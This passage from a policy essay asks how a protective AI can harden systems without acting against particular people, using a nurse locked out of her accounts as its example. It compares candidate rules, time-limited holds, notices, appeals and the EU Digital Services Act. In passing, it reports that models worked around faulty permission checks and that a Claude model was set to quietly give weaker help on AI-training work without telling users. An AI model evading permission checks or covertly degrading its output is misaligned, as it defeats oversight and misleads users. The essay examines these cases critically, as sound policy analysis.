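Faster repairs and fewer locks would suggest that patching was replacing judgements about people. If locks increased despite faster repairs, the third and fourth figures would help show whether deception or ban evasion was responsible. An increase in locks without more attacks or evasion would suggest that the owner's incentives were the cause.

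An experiment would give stronger evidence. Criminologists often compare a protected area with its surroundings and with a similar area further away. A health service could do the same by introducing AI patching and security keys at some hospitals a year before others. If the first hospitals then locked out fewer staff than the rest, hardening would have reduced the need for person-specific measures. A rise in attacks on unprotected hospitals with the same suppliers would suggest displacement, while a fall would suggest that the benefits had spread.

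## Where can the line between hardening and action against people be drawn?

An owner who wants to notice when a protective AI's job is widening needs a more exact instruction than "only harden our systems". Almost any lock or ban tightens access to something, so that instruction excludes very little. The owner could instead give the AI one of these seven rules:

- **Ownership.** Act only on systems that your owner controls.
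- **Passive defence.** Protect against threats in general, and take no direct action against a specific one.
- **General measures.** Treat all users alike, and never act on a judgement about one person, account, device or address.
- **Minor effects.** Do nothing that would cost anyone more than a little time or money.
- **Temporary effects.** Restrict people only in ways that end within a day and that you can undo.
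- **Prevention.** Restrict people to stop an attack, never to punish them or deter others.
- **Consent.** Restrict only people who have agreed to that kind of restriction.

The table applies each rule to the same seven cases. "Yes" means the rule allows the measure. The three-try lock lasts 15 minutes. The service blocks a range of shared addresses for a day because a few of them sent spam. In the last case, one odd login causes ten services that use the same AI to lock the nurse out for a day. All customers have accepted terms of service that cover these measures.

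| Case | Ownership | Passive | General | Minor | Temporary | Prevention | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-factor login for all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lock after three wrong passwords | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking a shared address range | Yes | No | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | No |
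| Payment refused on a risk score | Yes | No | No | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent closure of an email account | Yes | No | No | No | No | Depends | Yes |
| Same refusal at all ten services | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fixing a flaw is the only measure that all seven rules allow. Most people would probably also allow two-factor login and the short lock, but would not want an AI to close a twenty-year-old account or impose ten lockouts on its own authority. The rule about minor effects comes closest to matching these judgments, but it is the hardest for an AI to apply.

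### Ownership, passive defence and general measures

The ownership rule allows everything in the table. An owner should still keep the rule as an outer limit, because an AI confined to its owner's systems cannot damage an innocent person's computer that an attacker has taken over.

A rule that allows only passive defence would forbid the 15-minute lock as well as the permanent closure. The AI would have to let a stranger keep guessing the nurse's password unless its owner slowed down every login. An owner could also evade the rule easily. Instead of blocking addresses that send spam, an email provider could accept mail only from an approved list. It would take no action against any particular sender, but nobody outside the list could reach its users.

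The rule about general measures works better. It allows the patch and two-factor login, and it rules out the last four measures in the table. It doesn't clearly settle the three-try lock, because the limit is the same for every account and takes no judgement about anyone to apply, but the lock itself falls on one account. The rule is too strict about payments, since a bank that followed it could not stop even an obviously fraudulent one.

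It also invites owners to write general rules that fit particular people. A hospital that refused all logins from the country where the nurse's sister lives would name nobody, but might shut out only the nurse. Singapore's new law against scams could be used this way. It lets the police order a bank, phone company or online service to disable an account if they suspect that someone will use it for a scam. According to the minister's speech introducing the law, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026), an order may either identify the account or set conditions for picking out suspicious ones. Such conditions can be precise enough to catch a criminal network, but they could also cover most of a migrant community if its members typically open new accounts and send small sums abroad.

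An owner can test whether a proposed rule targets particular people by running it on last month's logins. If the rule would have shut out one person, or mostly members of one group, the AI should treat it as person-specific, however general its wording. The test is imperfect because a service may not know which groups its users belong to, and finding out would mean collecting more data about them.

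### How much harm, and for how long?

A refused payment of £40 hardly matters if the nurse is buying shoes, but it matters a great deal if she needs a taxi home at two in the morning. The loss also depends on how much she relies on a service and whether she has an alternative. An AI would need to know a lot about her life to apply the rule about minor effects accurately, and hardening was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

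Small losses also add up. An AI could take ten minutes from each of 100,000 people, almost 16,700 hours in total, without breaking the rule.

Time is much easier to measure, so a rule that allows only temporary restrictions is easier to check, but two of its results in the table are odd. It forbids a lasting requirement for two-factor login, which most people can meet in seconds, but allows all ten services to lock the nurse out at once, because each lock ends the next day. She may also miss a rent deadline, and a later apology can't undo that.

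The greater weakness is that a temporary measure can be renewed for years. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the European Union froze the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national whom the United Nations had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. He disputed the allegations. Courts had classed such freezes as temporary precautions, but this one was still in force in 2010. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Mr. Kadi wins second challenge to European asset freezing regulation* (2010), the EU's General Court doubted that this description still applied, because a freeze of that length might amount to a punishment. In 2013 the European Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, still called such measures preventive but held that they do substantial harm, partly because of how long they last and partly because they make the public suspicious of the person.

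A restriction with no end date has much the same effect as one that is repeatedly renewed. Wikipedia's blocking policy lets administrators stop people from editing for an indefinite time, but says that indefinite does not mean infinite, since an editor may later persuade someone to lift the block. The site's co-founder Sanger, in *End indefinite blocking*, objects that these blocks are typically permanent in practice, and that nearly half of all blocks in one two-week period were indefinite. His count shows that an exception for serious cases can become routine, though it doesn't show how many honest editors Wikipedia has lost, because many of the blocked accounts may have existed only for spam or vandalism.

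A limit on the total time works better than a limit on each restriction. Another Singaporean law lets the police restrict the bank accounts of people who seem about to send money to a scammer. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) reports that each order lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, for a maximum of six months. By 15 February 2026 the police had issued 12 orders (Shanmugam, 2026, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*). They had lifted one early because the person was no longer at risk, and two had ended only because they reached the maximum. The cap worked as intended in those two cases, although the people may still have been in danger.

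### Does the purpose matter?

Two American disputes depended on whether a security measure was really a punishment. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, because it feared Russia could exploit it. Congress then put the ban into law. Kaspersky argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. D.C. Circuit Breaker, a blog about the appeals court in Washington, explains that the judges considered, among other things, whether the ban served a purpose other than punishment. They found that it did. According to Justia's summary of *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), that purpose was to secure the government's own computers.

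The other dispute went the opposite way. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military used its models. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that the measure would also bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with the company. According to DW, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but thought it seemed to be punishing the company for its criticism. In August she ruled the label unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she pointed to the Pentagon's continuing efforts to work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

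Both measures named a single company, so a rule against person-specific measures would have stopped both. They differ in purpose, which Lin judged by comparing what the Pentagon did with what it said it feared. An owner can check a protective AI in the same way. If an email provider bans a customer as a danger to other users but still lets her message them through its chat service, danger is probably not the real reason for the ban.

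This kind of check is essential because an AI can give a preventive reason for almost any exclusion. Even a lifetime ban prevents something, since the banned person can't repeat the offence, at least from that account. Allowing deterrence makes the rule vaguer still. Wikipedia's blocking policy forbids blocks that punish but allows blocks that deter an editor from repeating bad conduct, and the editor may not feel the difference. Under a more practical test in the same policy, administrators should not usually block someone for an old incident once the risk of disruption has passed. A protective AI could likewise lift each restriction when the threat that justified it ends.

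Even an AI with the right purpose can do too much. The prevention rule allows all ten services to lock the nurse out, because each is trying to stop a thief.

### Who has agreed?

Terms of service can cover almost anything, so the consent rule allows permanently closing the nurse's account. It does not allow blocking the shared address range, because some people who use those addresses have never visited the service and have not agreed to anything. An intruder who attacks a hospital without opening an account there has not agreed to anything either, but it would be absurd to wait for his permission before acting against him.

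The Singaporean orders that protect scam victims are a harder test. The police use them as a last resort, typically when a victim won't stop sending money, so the person an order protects is also the one most likely to refuse it. The consent rule would forbid these orders. But the victim is consenting to something a scammer has deceived him about, which is a good reason to override him for a time. Ten of the 12 people under these orders asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed each time.

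Consent is more useful when it is specific. Some Wikipedia administrators will block editors who ask to be blocked, for example to force themselves to take a break. A bank could likewise let the nurse decide in advance whether it should hold any payment over £500 from a country she has not visited before. Few people will read dozens of such settings, so specific consent can supplement another rule but not replace it.

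### If there are only degrees

A sceptic could conclude from the table that there is no line. A 15-minute lock is a small nuisance, and one more minute never turns a nuisance into a serious harm, but enough added minutes would lock the nurse out of her account for ten years. The same is true of the number of services that refuse her and the number of people a general rule shuts out. On this view, the AI should weigh each case on its merits instead of pretending that a boundary separates hardening from action against people.

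A 24-hour limit is useful because an outsider can check whether an AI kept to it, but can't easily check whether the AI weighed a case well. The sceptic is right that nothing morally important happens between the 24th and the 25th hour. People don't change much on their eighteenth birthday either, but a legal age of adulthood is still useful because anyone can check it. If the AI weighs everything itself, its owner and users have to trust its opinion of particular people, which restricting it to hardening was meant to avoid.

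A rule with vague edges can also be useful if a person decides the doubtful cases. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators who are in doubt should consult colleagues rather than block. Singapore's new law will let software, including AI, order online services to act against scam content it has identified with high confidence, while officials assess the less certain cases. Goh added in his closing speech that officials would audit blocked websites and review the program's precision.

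It would be a mistake, however, to rely on the AI to recognize when it is in doubt, because an overconfident model, like the small ones that Canale trained, might never ask for help. It is safer to decide which cases go to a person using facts that anyone can verify, such as how long a restriction will last, how many services it affects and whether other people share the address. The rule must also cover what happens to the nurse while she waits, because sending the case to a person may make her worse off if her account stays locked until somebody has time to look at it.

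### A combined rule

None of the seven rules is good enough alone, but their strengths can be combined. An AI that acts only on its owner's systems could follow three instructions:

1. Use general measures freely, provided that people who cannot comply have another way in and that the measure does not single out one person or group.
2. Hold one account, payment or device, at one service, for up to 24 hours if there is specific evidence of an attack in progress. Restrict only what the attack depends on, and tell the person why. End the hold early if the evidence no longer supports it, and never hold the same person for more than three days in any 30.
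3. Leave any exclusion that lasts longer or reaches further to an authority outside the team that runs the AI.

The numbers are debatable, and a power station might choose different ones from a dating site. Duration and reach serve as proxies for how serious the harm is, because the AI can measure both without studying the nurse's life. The choice of outside authority also depends on the stakes. A small forum could use a moderator who had no part in the original decision, while a bank might need a regulator or a court.

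Under this rule, the AI could fix flaws, require two-factor login with an alternative for people without phones, and lock an account for 15 minutes after three wrong passwords. It could hold a suspicious payment for a day but not refuse it permanently. It could slow down all traffic during a burst of spam, but would need approval to block a shared address range, since that shuts out people it has not assessed. It could not close the email account permanently or pass its verdict to the other nine services, though each of them could still place a hold based on its own evidence.

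American brokerage firms work under a rule with a similar structure, issued by FINRA, the industry body that regulates them. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers customers who are 65 or older, or who cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. A firm may hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting the customer. It must start a review immediately and normally has to notify the customer and a trusted contact within two business days. The hold expires after 15 business days. The firm can extend it by 10 business days if its review supports the suspicion, and by another 30 only if it has also reported the case to a state agency or a court.

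FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) then proposed raising the maximum length of these holds from 55 to 145 business days, about 29 weeks, because the authorities often had not finished investigating and sometimes had not even replied. A firm could extend a hold three times, by 30 business days each, if it had asked the authority for an update and received none. FINRA also suggested a new five-day pause for suspected fraud against customers of any age. By August the proposed pause was ten days, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

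FINRA has good reasons, since an old person who loses her savings will seldom earn them back. But if a hold is extended whenever an authority does nothing, the authority no longer limits anything. Under the combined rule, a hold should end unless somebody outside decides to extend it.

An outside authority can even spread a refusal from one service to others. *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026) reports that Singapore's Parliament passed a law on 9 September that lets the police restrict a person's use of a service for up to three years. The police can also share details of a suspicious account with other companies, and Goh encouraged those companies to disable accounts without waiting for an order. The police will not tell people that their details have been shared, because that could warn a scammer. An authority with this much power protects the nurse only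 if it examines the evidence against her before other services act on it.

The law limits how much banking access people lose. Someone under a long restriction can still use a bank counter and receive a salary, but may lose online banking and cash machines. This is a good model for any lasting exclusion, because it removes the tools scammers need most and leaves the person able to pay the rent.

### What the combined rule costs

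The AI can still act within seconds, so the rule has few drawbacks in the first hours of an attack. Most of them appear after the first day. Suppose an email provider's AI places 1,000 holds a day, 600 on accounts that abusers control and 400 on honest users' accounts. If outside reviewers can decide only 700 cases a day, 300 holds will lapse without a decision. On average, 180 abusers will get their accounts back, along with 120 honest people. Reviewing those 300 cases at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours a day, or about ten more reviewers. A provider that cannot afford them has to accept more spam or make its AI more selective about which accounts it holds.

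Some victims will lose money that a longer hold would have saved. Goh described a 68-year-old man who believed he had found a remote job. He had already sent scammers about S$128,000, or 80 per cent of his savings, and was about to send another S$64,000 that he had borrowed. A one-day hold would help him only if somebody talked him out of the transfer or an outside authority acted before the hold ended.

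Requiring evidence of an attack in progress also has a drawback, because the first victim might lose money before the AI was allowed to act. Under the combined rule, an account that a scammer had bought but not yet used would usually stay open. Singapore set a lower threshold so that the police could disable an account before anyone used it for a scam.

The combined rule would also make warnings between services less effective. In a Singaporean trial, each suspicious account that the police shared with banks led the banks to find one more on average. Services could still share evidence under the rule, but each would have to check it before acting, and some would check too late. Goh also mentioned a woman who received a formal warning for letting scammers use her bank account, then let them use her accounts at two other banks. One of those accounts received S$8,000 from another victim. An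 outside authority could reasonably have restricted her at all three banks after the first case, but it would have had to act quickly.

Owners can reduce these drawbacks by asking for some decisions in advance. For example, a regulator could authorise every DNA supplier to refuse any order containing a known toxin gene and to warn the other suppliers immediately. Advance approval would be much harder to justify for email or bank accounts, where the AI would use it far more often and a mistake could leave someone unable to work or buy food.

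## What procedures could keep a protective AI on its side of the line?

A 24-hour limit on holding an account helps the nurse only if it is enforced. The safest way to enforce it is to have the hospital's account system reopen her account after a day unless a reviewer has approved an extension. The AI should not be able to change that setting, since Anthropic has caught its own models working around faulty permission checks.

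Software can enforce a deadline, but a person has to judge whether a hold was a mistake. That can happen only if the nurse knows that the AI locked her out and can reach somebody who will look at the evidence.

### The restriction that Claude users could not see

In June 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that it meant to hide from users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage describing it from a 319-page safety document. If someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models, for instance with the infrastructure for training them, Anthropic's safeguards would make Claude less effective. Claude would still answer, and the user would see no sign that anything had changed (Fortune, 2026). Requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, triggered a visible switch to a weaker model. Anthropic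 expected the hidden restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the secrecy within days. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), users would now see when a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own programs to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

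As with X's shadowban, users could not have contested a restriction they did not notice. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.03 per cent would be 3,000 requests. An honest student who sent one of them would have received poor code and probably blamed herself or the model, and Anthropic would have had no complaint to learn from.

Anthropic had a weak case for secrecy here. A person who sees a refusal can keep rephrasing the request until it succeeds, but Anthropic had already accepted that risk for hacking and biology, where a single success could do great damage.

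### How much should a notice reveal?

Suppose the hospital sends the nurse this message: "We locked your account at 8.04 p.m. because of a login from a new country. The lock ends at 8.04 p.m. tomorrow unless a reviewer extends it. To object, call this number." A thief who read it would learn only that logins from new countries look suspicious, which most thieves already know. The hospital can keep its scoring rules secret as long as it records them for a reviewer. It should send the message to her phone or a second address, because the thief may be reading her email.

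The objection that giving reasons teaches attackers is stronger when one attacker controls many accounts. Someone with 1,000 new accounts could change one detail at a time and compare the explanations. An owner can respond by giving full reasons to people who have long-standing accounts or prove their identity, and a general reason to everyone else.

Many countries require banks to report suspected money laundering and forbid them to tip off the customer. A bank that has made such a report can't tell an innocent customer why it is holding her money, but the law could let an independent reviewer examine the evidence in her place. It could also end the secrecy on a fixed date unless investigators ask for more time. Meanwhile, the bank could release enough for food and rent where the law permits. Even then, an innocent customer would wait longer than she should.

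### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a disabled account

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, published its first ruling on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, on 4 June 2026. The case concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It then disabled the account, which had nearly reached the number of violations, or strikes, that leads to an automatic ban.

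The Board upheld the ban because the threats were credible and earlier penalties had not changed the man's behaviour. It also found faults in the way Meta disables accounts:

- Meta reviewed the threats too slowly. The delay left the journalist in danger and gave the man fewer chances to correct himself.
- The rules are spread over several pages, and some contradict each other. One page mentions a 30-day restriction after five strikes, another after ten.
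- Reviewers have no clear framework for deciding which violations are "egregious" enough for an immediate ban.
- For those violations, Meta has no penalty between a permanent ban and letting the ordinary strike system continue.

Instagram's ordinary system has little effect short of a ban. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts, which many users never make. The Board suggested a read-only period, when users could see posts but not publish any.

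A read-only period would also suit many of the holds a protective AI imposes. The nurse could still check her shifts, and a thief in her account could read her messages but not write to her colleagues. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, likewise recommend time-outs and limits on particular features before a permanent ban. They cite strong evidence that removing prohibited posts makes users less likely to offend again.

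Graduated penalties give a determined abuser another chance at each step. Warnings also do nothing to stop a spam program, because nobody is reading them. A journalist facing death threats should not have to wait for the abuser's third warning. An owner therefore needs a way to skip steps in grave cases, but a mistake is then more serious because the user has had no earlier warning to dispute.

The Board accepted public comments on the case from more than 750 people. Many repeated complaints that users had made to reporters about child exploitation bans and appeals rejected within moments. Like those reports, the comments don't show how often Meta is wrong, but many seemed to involve immediate bans.

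The ruling gives such users little direct help. Meta chose the case, users cannot bring their own account bans to the panel, and the ruling offers principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations.

### Warning other services without spreading a mistake

Two of those principles can conflict. The Oversight Board wants companies to give banned users detailed reasons and a fair appeal, and also to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. The journalist's experience supports sharing, because she faced threats on several platforms and the man kept posting elsewhere after the ban. But if Meta misread a joke as a death threat, a warning could reach every other platform long before the user won an appeal.

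The Board partly anticipates this problem. It wants companies to exchange methods for telling real threats from rhetoric, and to pass on details of the threat and its context. But it does not propose any way for the accused person to learn about a report or correct it.

A few rules could make such a programme safer. The sender would pass on the threatening post itself, and each recipient would judge it. The report would expire after a set time. If the sender later reversed its ban, it would have to tell every recipient. Software could enforce some of this by blocking any verdict sent without the post. Choosing at random among several models would not help, since they would all receive the same accusation.

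Human review is probably fast enough for credible death threats, since people can read a few hundred posts a day. Spam arrives in millions of messages, so services will want to share it automatically, and a short expiry date then becomes the main protection.

### Reaching an appeal from outside the account

Anthropic lets banned Claude users log in to a restricted screen, where they can appeal, export their data or delete the account. The company may limit the export, depending on which rule it believes the user broke. This works well for most bans, because users who lose the service can still contest the decision.

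It would fail for someone in the nurse's position if a thief had changed her password, or if the AI had also locked the mailbox that receives her login codes. She needs a route that doesn't depend on anything the AI can lock, such as a telephone line or a staffed desk. A thief could call too, so a call should start a review but not unlock anything.

When an email provider should let the nurse export her mail depends on what it suspects. If it objects to something she did, it can let her download her letters immediately. If it suspects a thief is using her account, it should check her identity first, because an immediate download could give the thief twenty years of correspondence. An export also doesn't preserve her address, which other services use for password resets. Forwarding her incoming mail for a few months would solve much of that problem, and an abuser could not use forwarding to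 send spam.

An appeal also has to let people explain themselves, and someone with the power to reverse the decision has to read the explanation. Meta's system in the EU did not let people explain themselves, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta will add a text box and accept up to three files as evidence. The Commission made these changes binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to comply (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, called the improvement superficial because problems such as unjustified account bans remain.

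### Three remedies under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the most developed set of remedies so far. The text published by the Council of the EU sets them out in order:

1. **Statement of reasons (Article 17).** A service that removes or hides a post, stops payments or suspends an account must explain why, no later than the day the restriction begins. It must state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can object. Spam is exempt.
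2. **Internal complaint (Article 20).** The user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to software alone.
3. **Outside dispute settlement (Article 21).** The user can take the dispute to any certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. The user can also go to court at any stage.

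Users often win appeals against platforms' moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, the latest period with figures. The table shows those totals alongside the results of one dispute body, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

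| Type of case | Period | Decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Outside disputes, all bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions reviewed | By March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

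Much of the 85.5 per cent probably reflects missing evidence rather than mistakes by platforms. When a platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times. Users won 88 per cent of its cases when those decisions are included, compared with 59 per cent when staff could see the content.

The appeals process worked worst for account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms sent it the relevant content in fewer than 150. Most of the other users who received a decision therefore won without anyone examining their case, and the platform was free to ignore the result.

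Platforms differ widely in how often they follow the outside decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in almost 90 per cent of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent.

If a hold on an account expired unless the system's owner produced evidence in time, a user who won by default because the owner failed to do so would regain access. The owner would have to act to keep somebody out. Under the present European rules, the burden of acting falls on the user, who may still have no account after winning by default.

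The remedies also do not cover much of what a protective AI does. Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, but not the nurse's bank, her hospital or her private email. Article 17 applies when a service objects to something the user posted or stored, so it may not cover an account locked for suspected password theft. Eder and colleagues mention a Hungarian dispute body that rejected cases where a platform had suspended a hacked account. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it cannot help many of the Meta users who deny posting such material. Some of these people may still have a right to human review under Article 22 of the GDPR.

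### Floods of appeals and reviewers who always agree

Because spammers can appeal too, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently send plainly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a time. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, twice as many as for repeatedly posting illegal content. YouTube imposed about 92 per cent of them. It reversed its original decision in only 9.6 per cent of the complaints it decided, compared with 46.2 per cent at TikTok. YouTube's users may send more unfounded complaints, or YouTube may dismiss complaints too readily. We can't tell which from these figures, because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded and whom to suspend for sending them.

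A refundable fee is another defence. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which people paid to take a complaint to an outside body and got the money back if they won. Platforms' decisions became more accurate, but the outside body's decisions were binding in the game. Under the final EU law, such decisions are non-binding and the fee is optional. Users can choose among eleven bodies, and because any that charges loses business, none now charges a fee.

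Sullivan and colleagues are affiliated with an industry partnership that works with platforms, and platforms pay for these disputes whoever wins. Their argument still has some force, because a €10 deposit would make a spammer risk €10,000 to contest 1,000 bans, while an innocent user would get the money back if the reviewers decided correctly. But the deposit would also deter people who cannot spare €10 or do not trust the reviewers.

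Skeadas and colleagues would reserve mandatory human review for permanent bans on established accounts run by a person. An abuser's script can create hundreds of accounts a second, and each review takes a person's time. Under this rule, a person would carefully review the nurse's twenty-year-old mailbox before the provider closed it, but might not review an account opened two minutes ago. New users would be less protected, though they would also lose less if they were banned.

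Owners have to choose which cases people review because of the workload. If each case takes 15 minutes and a reviewer works about 1,000 hours in six months, reviewing all 11.4 million bans that Anthropic issued in the first half of 2026 would take about 2,850 people. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would take about 100.

Human review is worth doing only if the reviewers sometimes disagree with the machine's decision. The Oversight Board observed that an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process. A tired reviewer who sees "99 per cent likely fraud" at the top of the screen may add little more than a second automated check would.

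An owner can test whether reviewers are judging cases for themselves by mixing known mistakes into their queue. If they release only 5 of 50 people whom the owner knows to be innocent, they are mostly approving whatever the AI decided. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's verdict should help, though it slows them down. Someone outside the team should run the test, because the team has a reason to choose easy cases.

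### Error figures that others can compare

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how accurate their automated tools are. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format that lets researchers compare companies. But according to Maynard, Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how many succeeded.

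A reversal rate is also a poor target. SHEIN, an online marketplace, reversed its decision in 93.5 per cent of the complaints it decided, which could mean that its first decisions were bad, that its reviewers are generous, or that sellers complain only when they have a strong case. An owner who wanted a better figure could reject more appeals. If people outside the company checked a random sample of all blocks, the result would be harder to improve in that way.

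The Oversight Board adds a useful demand to count immediate bans separately from those that follow repeated violations, and to name the rule behind each. The owner of a protective AI could also publish how many holds reached the 24-hour limit and how many of these a reviewer extended. If reviewers extended 99 per cent of them, the limit would end very few holds.

### Which safeguards work at machine speed?

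An attack can spread within minutes, but Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute. An AI that waited for an appeal decision before acting would be too late to stop such an attack. The table separates what software can do when it blocks something from what needs more time.

| Safeguard | How soon it can work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a short reason | Seconds | An attacker learns that the system has noticed something |
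| Narrow hold with an automatic end | Seconds | Some attackers regain access |
| Ban on sending verdicts to other services | Seconds | Other services react later |
| Data export | Seconds for a conduct ban; after an identity check for suspected theft | An abuser may keep some material |
| Human review | Hours to a day | Salaries |
| Outside appeal | Weeks | Fees, and a long wait for innocent people |
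| Published error figures | Months | Staff time, and some help to attackers |

The automatic safeguards can limit the damage from a mistake, but they rarely correct one. Correcting a mistake requires evidence that the AI did not have, such as the nurse's explanation that she is visiting her sister, and a person who is allowed to accept it. That takes time, so the owner needs to decide how much access the nurse has to her account while she waits.

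One workable sequence for an email provider starts with a 24-hour hold on outgoing mail. Within that time, a reviewer outside the team that runs the AI either lets the hold end or extends it based on the evidence so far. If the provider then decides to close the account, the nurse can still export her letters and receive forwarded mail during an outside appeal. The closure becomes final only if the appeal fails or if she does not appeal within six months, the minimum that European law allows for an internal complaint.

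For a credible death threat, the provider would immediately block the entire account and have a person review the decision the same day. It would still keep the account's contents until the appeal was over, because deleting them would not help stop an attack and is the only step a successful appeal could not undo.
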